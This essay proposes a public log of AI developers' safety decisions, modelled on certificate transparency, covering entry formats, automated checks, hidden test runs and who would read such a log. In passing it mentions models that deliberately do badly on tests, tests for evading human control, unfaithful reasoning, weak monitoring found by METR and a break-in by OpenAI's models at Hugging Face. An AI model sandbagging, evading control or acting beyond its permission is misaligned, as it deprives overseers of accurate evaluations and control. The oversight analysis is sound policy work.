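The dates in a log would only partly help to enforce California's 30-day deadline. They could prove when a developer published its new framework, but the 30 days start when the developer makes the change. If its staff had been following the new rules for months before publication, the evidence would be in the company's internal records.

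## What a log of AI safety decisions would contain and what a program could check

Most of the rules about what a certificate may contain are precise enough for a program to check. Such a program, called a linter, tests a certificate against rules such as the limit on how long a certificate may last. Whether a program could do the same for a log of AI safety decisions depends on what the entries contain and how developers word their promises.

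### What linters found in certificates

In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018) turned two sets of certificate rules into ZLint, a linter with 220 checks, and ran it on about 240 million certificates. Of the certificates from 2012, 12.4 per cent broke at least one binding rule, compared with 0.02 per cent of those from 2017. The number of faulty certificates fell from 287,454 to 23,207, even though there were about 44 times as many certificates from 2017.

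Linters don't explain most of this drop, because the rate had already fallen to 0.5 per cent in 2015 and the linter that inspired ZLint came out in early 2016. Kumar and colleagues attributed the low overall rate to a few large CAs that rarely made mistakes. Let's Encrypt had 13 faulty certificates out of 37 million. Nearly half of the organisations in the data, mostly small ones, had made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates.

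Most of the errors were clerical, such as filling in the list of domain names incorrectly, but they can indicate more serious problems. Among organisations that had issued more than 100,000 certificates, those with higher error rates were also more likely to have lost browsers' trust.

Linters also have bugs. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* reported high error rates for seven organisations, then withdrew them in its errata because software bugs had caused them. Two of the seven, D-Trust and Microsec, had pointed out the problems.

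A linter also covers only the rules that someone has programmed. ZLint had 594 checks when Zhang and colleagues studied certificates containing international text, but they had to write 50 more. They found 249,281 faulty certificates out of 34.8 million (0.72 per cent), and the new checks flagged a third of these.

At first, people mostly ran linters on certificates that CAs had already issued. Horvath reported in *NETLOCK* that in April 2024 someone told the CA NETLOCK that a public ZLint check showed an error in one of its certificates. When an error is found after a certificate is issued, the CA may have to revoke the certificate and ask its customer to install another. A CA can avoid this by running the linter before it signs the certificate.

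Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry* reports that experiments led by Chrome's team in spring 2024 found widespread misissuance. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, then voted to require linting before signing. Its *Ballot SC075* (2024) records 25 CAs and three browser makers in favour and none against. The requirement took effect on 15 March 2025.

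No linter can check that requirement, because a certificate looks the same whether or not the CA tested it first. The German CA D-Trust violated the requirement for more than a year. Entschew (2026) reports in *D-Trust* that the company had decided in 2024 that its existing checks were good enough. In March 2026 those checks passed 19 precertificates that were valid for longer than the rules allowed, and a linter caught them only after signing. Outsiders asked on Mozilla's public ticket how D-Trust tested certificates before signing. The company brought in an external reviewer and concluded that it had issued 57,565 certificates without a proper check. It revoked all that were still valid.

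### Eight kinds of entry

Parts of a format for AI safety records already exist. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for logs of signed statements, such as test results and release approvals, about software and other products. The server checks that a statement meets the log's entry conditions, records it and returns a receipt, much as a certificate log returns an SCT. Each statement can name its subject, such as one version of a product, so that readers can find everything logged about it. The standard does not prescribe what the statements contain.

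*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a format for test results. Each record covers one evaluation run and gives the model, the settings, who ran the test and how to read the score. A program checks the format of each record before the record enters a public collection.

A log of safety decisions would also need plans and approvals. It could have eight kinds of entry.

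| Entry | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Framework version | Hash of the full text; version label; date it takes effect; version it replaces |
| Model identity | Hash of the weights; hashes of the standing instructions, filters and tools; the version it came from |
| Evaluation plan | Model and framework entries; tests and number of runs; time, tools and attempts allowed; safeguards on or off; threshold; due date |
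| Run start | Plan and model entries; hash of the test software; who is running the test |
| Result | Run entry; score and margin of error; hash of the complete transcript; departures from the plan |
| Approval | Yes, no or conditional; model and framework entries; results relied on; who decided; objections |
| Release | Approval and model entries; who can use the model |
| Incident | Model entry; what happened; when it happened and when staff discovered it |

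Every entry would also include the developer's signature and the time the log's operator received the entry. The operator has to supply the time because a developer could give a false date, as WoSign did on its certificates. Some fields might contain only a hash commitment, which commits the developer to a document's exact contents without revealing them.

Some of the less obvious fields address known problems in reporting test results. Batzner and colleagues point out that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a common test of knowledge with one test program and 48.8 with another, so a score means little unless readers know which software produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests on chemical and biological dangers, warns against reporting only results from models with safeguards already applied. Such a model may look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets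 around the safeguards.

The framework entry needs a hash because a version label can be ambiguous. In November 2026 the CA/Browser Forum dropped a rule requiring CAs that issue email certificates to record the "relevant version number" of the method they used to check an applicant. Nobody could enforce the rule because it was unclear which number CAs had to record.

The fields would have to be compulsory. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records so that they can include older results, and nearly 99 per cent of the runs in their collection do not identify the service that ran the model. WoSign had a similar problem after it let applicants prove control of a website through an unsafe port (one of a computer's numbered channels). It listed 72 affected certificates, but Mozilla recounts that a customer then described another. WoSign admitted that it could not guarantee a complete list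 because its system had not recorded the ports directly.

A developer would fix a mistake in an entry by adding a correction that points to the original. Batzner and colleagues already handle errors this way, and never change a record after accepting it.

### A release in eleven entries

Suppose a developer called Fennick is preparing to release a model called Tern in 2027. In its framework, Fennick promises to log a plan before testing, approve a release only after logging the result of every planned test, release only the version it approved, and log any incident within 15 days of discovering it.

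| No. | Logged | Entry | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 January | Framework version | Version 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 March | Model identity | Tern, with a hash beginning 7c1e |
| 3 | 2 March | Evaluation plan | Under framework 3.0, test 7c1e for help with cyberattacks (A), help with biological weapons (B) and evading human control (C). The threshold for A is 40 per cent of tasks |
| 4 | 3 March | Run start | Test A on 7c1e |
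| 5 | 3 March | Run start | Test B on 7c1e |
| 6 | 9 March | Result | Test A: 43 per cent of tasks |
| 7 | 12 March | Framework version | Version 3.1, with the threshold for A raised to 50 per cent |
| 8 | 15 March | Approval | Release of 7c1e under framework 3.1, relying on entry 6 |
| 9 | 18 March | Result | Test B: below the threshold |
| 10 | 22 March | Release | Tern, with a hash beginning e05b, relying on entry 8 |
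| 11 | 20 April | Incident | A customer used Tern to break into a company's network. Staff discovered this on 1 April |

A program could find five breaches or warning signs by comparing the entries.

| Problem | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before results | Time of the approval with times of the planned results | Fennick approved Tern three days before logging the result of test B |
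| Planned run with no result | Tests in the plan with tests in the results | Test C has neither a start nor a result |
| Framework changed midway | Framework in the plan with framework in the approval | The plan uses 3.0 and the approval uses 3.1 |
| Different model released | Hash in the approval with hash in the release | Fennick approved 7c1e and released e05b |
| Missed deadline | Discovery date with the time of logging | Fennick took 19 days instead of 15 |

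Some of these may have innocent explanations. The file e05b could be the approved model stored at lower precision to run faster, which would change its hash. Test C may have stopped because its software broke. Fennick could explain either in another entry, and an expert could ask for evidence. Fennick would find it harder to explain why it raised the threshold three days after the model exceeded it.

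The program's finding that Fennick missed the deadline depends on a discovery date that Fennick supplies. If Fennick had given the date as 6 April, the program would have found nothing wrong. It would also have accepted a score of 33 per cent in entry 6 if someone had typed that instead of 43.

All five comparisons except the deadline use more than one entry. The certificate linter that Zhang and colleagues adapted tests one certificate at a time and can't apply rules that depend on earlier ones. A program for AI records would have to read the whole log, as the free checker for the log of Go packages does. transparency.dev suggests that checker as a template, since another log would mainly need different download code and rules.

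The log's server could run these comparisons itself, but it should still accept most entries that fail them, because refusing Fennick's early approval would keep the evidence of it out of the log. Certificate logs likewise accept certificates that CAs should never have issued. The server should reject an entry with a missing field or an invalid signature.

### Which promises a program can check

A program can check Fennick's promises because they concern dates, order and matching files. Some rules in real frameworks are of this kind, but others need an expert who can read the documents behind the entries, and others concern facts that no log would contain.

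*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the OpenAI clauses in the next table, and Zhu describes the others.

| Clause | Who could check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's former response to a high-risk model: "Do not release" | A program | It can look for a release after a result above the threshold |
| Anthropic's former promise to keep a list of abilities that may need stronger safeguards | A program and an expert | The program can check that the list exists, and the expert can judge what is missing from it |
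| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | A program and an expert | The program can check that the group decided before the release, and the expert can judge whether the safeguards were sufficient |
| Outside auditors validate OpenAI's security controls "regularly" | An expert | A program would need an interval, such as 12 months |
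| Google DeepMind's threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | An expert | The earlier wording gave a doubling as an example, which a program could have compared with a measurement |
| An OpenAI safeguard: "Model's reasoning is provided faithfully and interpretably to humans to review" | Nobody, from a log alone | A transcript contains the reasoning the model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer |

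Many clauses would have to be split, with a program checking that a decision was made and an expert judging whether it was right. Certificate rules rarely need to be split. ZLint's first version covered 95 per cent of the certificate-related clauses in the industry's basic rules, largely because those rules specified formats, lengths and dates.

Linters also report breaches of "must" rules as errors and breaches of "should" rules as warnings. Frameworks often use even weaker wording. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group will consider outside experts' opinions on OpenAI's safeguards "if provided". OpenAI could release a model without asking any outside expert and still comply with that provision, so a program would have no breach to report.

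Developers could make more of their promises checkable by replacing "regularly" with an interval or "substantially" with a number. However, Zhu found 69 material changes to thresholds and the events that trigger action, and noted that revisions repeatedly removed a number. Still, a precise threshold isn't always better, because a developer can meet it with a test that measures the wrong thing.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why that judgement is difficult. A test that finds no dangerous ability is reassuring only if three assumptions hold. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, and they must have drawn out its full abilities. A model that fails the test tasks must also be unable to do the real, more dangerous ones.

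Experts may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing a model, because they can compare their own methods with what an attacker would try. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to do so for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered, or deliberately do badly on the test. Some of the most important questions about such models therefore belong in the third class at present.

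Under one proposal, developers would publish their assumptions with a justification for each, outside experts would review them, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. Logging these assumptions with the evaluation plan would let experts judge what the developer had assumed before it saw the results.

### Runs that nobody logs

Browsers can refuse an unlogged certificate, but a developer can benefit from an evaluation run without showing it to anyone, because its staff know what the model can do as soon as the run ends. If they dislike the result and don't log it, the log looks the same as if the run had never happened.

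This matters because rerunning a test is cheap. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, writes that another version of an experiment can take seconds and cost pennies, and that the versions researchers discard are often missing from the published paper. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment, varying the model, the instructions and the treatment of unusual answers, among other things. The experiment measured anchoring, a tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. Some versions showed a strong effect, some showed none, and others showed the reverse.

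Suppose a model exceeds a danger threshold in 80 per cent of test runs. A developer that runs the test once has a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring result. With *n* independent runs, the chance of at least one reassuring result is 1 − 0.8^*n*, which is 67 per cent for five runs and 89 per cent for ten. The developer could then log only a reassuring run.

Other fields have responded to selective reporting by asking researchers to register their plans in advance. Clinical researchers have done this for decades, and ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, has more than half a million entries. Psychologists took it up after a large project in 2015 repeated published studies and got statistically significant results in 36 per cent of the repeats, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. According to the research that Vaccaro reviews, studies with registered plans tend to report smaller effects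 and more often find no effect.

Similarly, a developer that logged its evaluation plan before testing could no longer quietly drop a planned run, move the threshold after seeing the score, or choose the most favorable of several measures. In Fennick's case, a reader would not know that test C is missing if the plan had not listed it.

Unlike psychologists, who usually hope to find an effect, AI developers usually hope to find nothing dangerous, and the easiest way to find nothing is to run a weak test. The plan therefore has to set a minimum testing effort, including the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. An expert would still have to judge whether that effort was enough.

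Registration also doesn't stop a developer from running a test privately 20 times, finding settings that produce a low score, registering those settings and then running the test once more for the record. Vaccaro's template includes a question about how many versions researchers tried beforehand, but researchers could answer it falsely.

*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to show that the rules came before the results. The file for each run records which version of the code produced it and whether that code had unsaved changes. A published list of hashes makes later changes to the files detectable. This is stronger evidence than a researcher's word, but the researcher still controls the code's history and the files. The project is adding a public registry and cryptographic timestamps for its next series, but these would not reveal a run whose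 file the researcher never published.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. When an agency adopts a policy, it signs a list of hashes covering the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software, and puts the list in a public log. Before an evaluation, protected hardware reports what it has loaded, and an outside verifier compares this with the list. An AI developer could prove in the same way that a run followed its registered plan, but could still carry out other runs on ordinary hardware.

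Another rule could require every approval to cite the logged runs it relies on. A favourable result could then support a release only if the developer had logged it, much as Chrome accepts a certificate only if it has SCTs. But the developer would not need to cite unfavourable results, so the rule would give it no reason to log them.

With both rules in force, a developer could still run a test outside the plan and hide a bad result. To catch that, readers would need a second record that the developer does not control, as Zhao and colleagues argued for AI agents' emails. For example, an outside body could hold the questions for a test and log each request for them. The developer might keep a copy and practise on it, so the body would have to supply new questions each time. This would cover only that body's tests, and a developer's staff could still write and run their own.

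### Operators and volume

The certificate logs show that a few companies can run such a system, including some with an interest in what it records. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) found that 73 per cent of the certificates it studied were in logs run by Google, two-thirds in Cloudflare's and about half in DigiCert's. All three also issue certificates or own a CA.

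Certificate log operators are obvious candidates to run an AI log because they already have suitable software and experienced staff. Universities and non-profits would be more independent of the developers but would need steady funding. A government body could also run one, such as the EU's AI Office, which already receives framework updates. However, developers outside the EU might object to a foreign government controlling the only copy of their records.

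No single operator would have to be acceptable to everyone, because the rules could require receipts from two operators, as with certificates. At least one would have to be independent of all AI developers. Each developer could also keep a copy of the others' entries, as Google will initially expect of CAs that issue Merkle Tree Certificates.

The number of records would not be an obstacle. By May 2026, Batzner and colleagues had collected more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models from many testers. The certificate log Tuscolo2026h2 normally received about 20 submissions a second. At that rate, it would take in 200,000 entries in less than three hours. Developers run many more tests than they publish, but a single log could accept 1.7 million entries a day at the same rate.

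Checking the entries would also be quick. In 2018, ZLint tested 327,000 certificates an hour on one processor core. Comparing AI entries with one another would take longer, but the log would be tiny compared with the more than 70 billion certificate log entries that Zhang and colleagues searched. The complete test transcripts would be far larger than the entries, so developers would store the transcripts themselves and log a 32-byte hash of each.

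## Who would read a log of AI safety decisions

If Fennick logged a false score for test A, no program would detect it. Someone who knows the real score would have to read the entry and have a reason to object.

The person who can recognize a false certificate in a log is usually the website's owner, who also suffers if an attacker uses it. Evaluation runs have no equivalent reader. The developer's staff know which tests they ran, but the developer has little reason to expose its own false entries. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the harm falls on people who never heard of the test. Hardly anyone would benefit enough from a careful reading of the log to do it themselves, even though everyone would benefit a little.

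Several groups could still do part of an owner's job.

| Reader | What it could recognise | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog groups and journalists | A decision that seems to break a published promise | Donations, subscriptions, advertising |
| Rival developers | An implausible score or method | Sales of competing models |
| Evaluators with confidential access | An entry that leaves out something in the developer's files | Donations, grants or fees |
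| Government institutes | The same, if the developer gives them access | Taxes |
| Outside testers | A false or missing entry about their own test | Fees or grants |
| Employees | A false or missing entry about their own work | The developer |
| Insurers | Missing evidence of a safeguard that a policy requires | Premiums |

The people who know most about a developer's tests also tend to depend most on the developer, for their wages or for access.

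### Watchdogs, journalists and rivals

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, runs the AI Policy Watchtower. Zhu describes it as recording edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits. Finding these edits requires only an earlier copy of each document, not inside knowledge. The group would probably read a log of framework versions without being paid to.

The Midas Project also compares what companies do with what they promised. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its makers or sabotages safety research,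 and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for whether a model could work on its own for long periods, and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped rankings for working independently. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

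A log of OpenAI's evaluation plan could have settled part of this dispute by showing whether OpenAI already interpreted the framework this way before it tested the model. Readers would still have needed to see the tests to judge whether the model lacked the ability.

Small watchdogs are also vulnerable to legal pressure. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Encode, a three-person policy group, had publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to critics, including Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

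Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more welcoming of scrutiny. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his long reply to nine criticisms from Encode's Nathan Calvin. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the matters better, and said the public benefits from people whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. But a three-person group still has to find a lawyer when a company objects to that scrutiny.

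Journalists quickly report changes that make good stories. A day after OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1. Journalists could spot those gaps because the models were public, but they would have no such clue that a developer had left an evaluation run out of a log.

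Some people read safety documents without being paid to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is, summarised Anthropic's 186-page report the day after its release. The post drew attention to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Such readers are valuable, but they choose what interests them, and a smaller developer's routine entries might attract nobody.

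Rival developers have the expertise to question a suspicious result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers at AI companies study each other's system cards and risk reports, partly because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. They read mainly to learn how others train and monitor models. A company might also enjoy exposing a competitor's weakness, unless it had the same one.

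### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has compared what Anthropic tells the public with what it writes internally. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models act on goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

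The reviewers had the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring, and a public log with the same omissions would mislead its readers in the same way.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review fairly lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions at its request.

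Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much deeper access on 15 October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

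METR published two studies in November that were based on closer access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, though the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers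 more. A program comparing log entries with a threshold of two would have found nothing wrong.

The public cannot fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers about the redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

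In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

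Such ties are common in a small field. Transformer's article calling for more transparency disclosed that its author's partner worked at Google DeepMind, and that its main funder employed one of the experts it quoted. METR's ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic in public. METR (2026) wrote in May that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published its original review and an updated one, and described the differences.

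Gyges's point about access is harder to answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study's terms allowed a company to drop out without public notice. If each developer had to log the start of an outside review, readers would notice when no result followed.

Government institutes are less exposed to this pressure because taxpayers fund them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers and could compare log entries with its own results. But it too relies largely on developers' cooperation. And a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may hesitate to embarrass them.

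### Testers and employees as part-owners

An outside tester is the reader most like a website's owner in Certificate Transparency. Suppose an independent laboratory ran test A on Tern and recorded a score of 43 per cent. If Fennick logged 33 per cent, the laboratory would see at once that the entry didn't match its own result. It would also notice if Fennick had logged nothing, an omission no watchdog could detect from the log.

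Some testers already have the records they would need to check entries in the log. METR (2026) has used its own set of software tasks to estimate "time horizons" for many Claude models, a measure of how long a task they can complete. It could check any entry that reported one of those estimates. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which could check entries that reported their own evaluations.

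The log's rules could make it nearly automatic for testers to check that their results were recorded correctly. Each entry would name the tester, whose software would compare the entry with the original result, much as a phone checks the log of its owner's encryption keys. Better still, the tester could sign the result before the developer logged it. The developer could still leave out the result, but changing the score would invalidate the signature.

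This would cover only tests by outsiders, and developers run many of their own. Testers also have to be free to dispute what a log records about their work. Brundage and colleagues found that contracts between developers and outside assessors are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence what assessors publish and when. A log should therefore accept entries only from testers whose contracts allow such disputes.

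Employees can check some of the entries on the developer's internal tests. A manager named in an approval knows whether they gave it, for which model, and whether the entry leaves out an objection. They also have a motive to correct a false entry, since they could be blamed for a decision they never made. The engineer who ran Fennick's missing test C knows whether it crashed or produced an unwelcome score.

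A single employee rarely sees all of an organisation's decisions. Zhu draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which specialisation kept each part of the organisation from seeing how departures from the rules added up. A log could help because the engineer who ran test C could see that managers had approved the release without its result.

Employees who speak up can lose their jobs, and until recently some also faced contractual limits. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that after public criticism in May 2024, OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its future contracts and released most former employees from existing ones. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns. An employee who finds a false log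 entry would still need a confidential way to report it, since only a few people may know enough to have made the complaint.

### Duties, fees and rewards

The people named in an entry would have the easiest duty. Each tester and approver could have 14 days to confirm or dispute it, and a program could list the entries that nobody had confirmed. Some people would confirm every entry without reading it, but an investigator could later hold their signed confirmations against them.

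A general duty to read the log is harder to enforce, because a government office that reports no problems may have checked every entry or none. The office should have to publish what it examined and how, so that someone else can repeat a sample of the checks.

Companies that monitor certificates charge the website owners who benefit from the monitoring. Few people would have a similar reason to pay for monitoring an AI log, though insurers might. Brundage and colleagues list insurers among those who need to verify that a developer's promised safeguards exist. An insurer could charge a developer more if the log lacked results for a planned test. But an insurer loses no more than the policy limit, so it would have less reason to look for signs of a disaster that would cause much greater losses.

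For those risks, developers could pay into a common fund and a public body could choose the monitor, so a developer could not replace a strict monitor with a more lenient one. A 0.1 per cent levy on a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in SB 53, would raise $500,000 a year, about the price of one of the limited audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which should apply to monitors too.

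Rewards would be most useful for breaches that leave no trace in the log. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An AI regulator could offer employees a similar share for evidence of a test that their company hid. There is less need to pay for breaches that a program can find, because anyone could run it and collect the money. A reward that depends on a fine is worth nothing if the regulator never acts. Open rewards could also attract so many trivial complaints that the regulator might miss a serious one, just as Cloudflare missed Fina's certificates among false alarms.

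Asking the people named in an entry to confirm it seems the best place to start, because it costs little and they know things that nobody else does. A paid monitor could then concentrate on disputed entries and on tests that no outsider had seen.

### Disclosure that nobody reads

Transparency.dev compares an unread log to security cameras in a shop where nobody watches the screens. Sceptics of disclosure worry that customers who see the cameras will assume a guard is watching. Politicians might likewise treat a public log as a reason not to pay for inspections.

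Even a careful reader may learn little from a log. Zhu cites the researchers Ananny and Crawford, who argue that the ideal of transparency confuses seeing with knowing. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's biological test results for o1-preview. The analyst could not tell whether the model met the company's definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could either. Gyges thinks weak oversight can be worse than useless, and writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

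Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that companies' present safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra proposes publishing much more of the underlying evidence so that outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid development than company employees do, could reach their own conclusions. These scientists could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to rely on a friendly one. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The report explains METR's methods and much of its evidence, but omits METR's code and the exact instructions METR gave to the AI models it used.

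This reply works only if the log contains enough evidence to examine. If it does, the log may not need many readers, since one person, Andrew Ayer, found the Symantec certificates that led to the company's removal. If entries give only a score and the word "approved", the sceptics are right that the log would mostly reassure people. The log's website could reduce that danger by showing beside each entry who outside the developer had checked it, and leaving the space blank if nobody had.

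## What log entries could keep secret

Developers would have good reasons to hide parts of their public log entries. Between 2014 and 2018, certificate authorities (CAs) and their customers argued unsuccessfully for hiding parts of certificates.

### The dispute over machine names

Many companies use publicly trusted certificates on machines the public never visits, such as a payroll server. The certificate gives the machine's full name, so compulsory logging publishes a partial map of the company's internal network, and nobody can delete it later. From April 2014, drafts of a successor to the 2013 standard therefore included a way to hide names, according to the IETF's *State of Redaction*. A CA would log payroll.example.com as ?.example.com, while the certificate would keep the full name.

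The question of which names CAs could hide became urgent when Google told Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Two months before that deadline, Sleevi (2016) put the question to a public mailing list in *Policy Discussion*. Unlimited redaction was unacceptable because an entry for ?.com would be useless to everyone. One possible compromise was to allow ?.secret.example.com but not ?.example.com, so a company would have had to group its private machines under a visible subdomain.

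Symantec's Sanjay Modi replied that most customers who had opted out of logging used names like secret.example.com. They would have had to rename their machines and change the software that relied on those names. Peter Bowen, another participant, argued that owners should not have to expose more of their networks to get security, and that some might leave connections unencrypted instead. Bowen also knew of large networks, disconnected from the internet, that several organisations shared. These organisations used public CAs because everyone's computers already trusted them.

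The main objection was that monitors often needed the hidden part of the name. Suppose the owner of example.com buys the certificate for its main site, www.example.com, from one CA, while a contractor running cdn.example.com uses another. If the second CA logs ?.example.com, a monitor cannot tell whether the contractor has renewed its certificate or an attacker has obtained one for the main site, so it has to raise an alarm for every such entry.

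Redaction would also have hindered readers who did not own the domain. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a summary of the arguments, notes that readers had caught CAs accepting names with spaces or invalid characters, errors that redaction would have hidden. Supporters of redaction answered that it would hide only part of the name, so monitors could still find nearly all the rule violations they were already finding.

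Opponents also expected overuse of redaction. Sleevi imagined a CA offering customers a big, bright checkbox for redaction and a tiny link for full logging. Andrew Ayer proposed allowing redaction only if the domain's owner had published a record permitting it. Sleevi liked this idea, but it did not solve what Sleevi called the "recourse" problem.

A domain owner who finds an unexpected entry for ?.example.com needs to know the full name. The CA might refuse to provide it, or might have lost it or gone out of business. But if owners had a right to the full names, an attacker who briefly took over a domain could use that right to map the real owner's network. Letting the original applicant veto requests for the full name would not help, because the applicant might be the attacker.

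### Chrome's refusal and Symantec's separate log

Sleevi announced in *Name Redaction* (May 2016) that Chrome would not count redacted entries as proper logging. If a CA put them in logs that Chrome trusted, Google would treat them as misissued. Google was willing to reconsider if someone solved the recourse problem.

Symantec put its redacted entries in a separate log called Deneb. In June, Ayer pointed out that one of Symantec's redacted precertificates was also in two logs that Chrome trusted. Anyone can copy entries between logs, and Modi said that Symantec couldn't control what others did with Deneb's entries. Full certificates can also leak, since anyone who receives one from a server can submit it to a log. Mozilla noted that the search site crt.sh already listed redacted entries whose full versions had become public.

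A January 2017 draft by Rob Stradling and Eran Messeri would have replaced each private part of a domain name with a hash. An owner could hash the names of its own machines and look for matches, but an attacker could do the same with common names such as "mail" or with every number up to a million. The draft mentions Ayer's alternative of adding a random value to each hash and including that value only in the final certificate. This would stop attackers from guessing names, but it would also stop an owner who had never seen the certificate from checking the entry.

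In March 2017, Rowley wrote in *Draft agenda* (2017) that most people were "stumped on how to move forward". By July, the agenda for the IETF's *trans session* (2017) listed redaction's proponents as "Missing In Action", and the redaction draft expired that month. In November, Hall tried to revive the idea on behalf of several CAs in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* (2017). Hall wanted to protect internet-connected cameras and cars, and proposed that CAs settle disputes between a domain's owner and the person who had requested the certificate. Stradling replied that he would resume work only if the group made progress on Google's concerns and others helped.

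Chrome began requiring logging for all new certificates in April 2018 and did not allow redaction. Hashing part of a domain name had been fairly easy, but nobody had found a safe way to decide who could see the full name. Google could also refuse redaction without anyone else's agreement.

### Workarounds and scanners

Companies can still hide some names by using a wildcard certificate. A certificate for \*.example.com covers payroll.example.com without naming it, but it hides only the leftmost part of the name. Hall also warned that companies might put a wildcard certificate's private key on hundreds of servers. A thief who stole the key from one server could then impersonate all of them.

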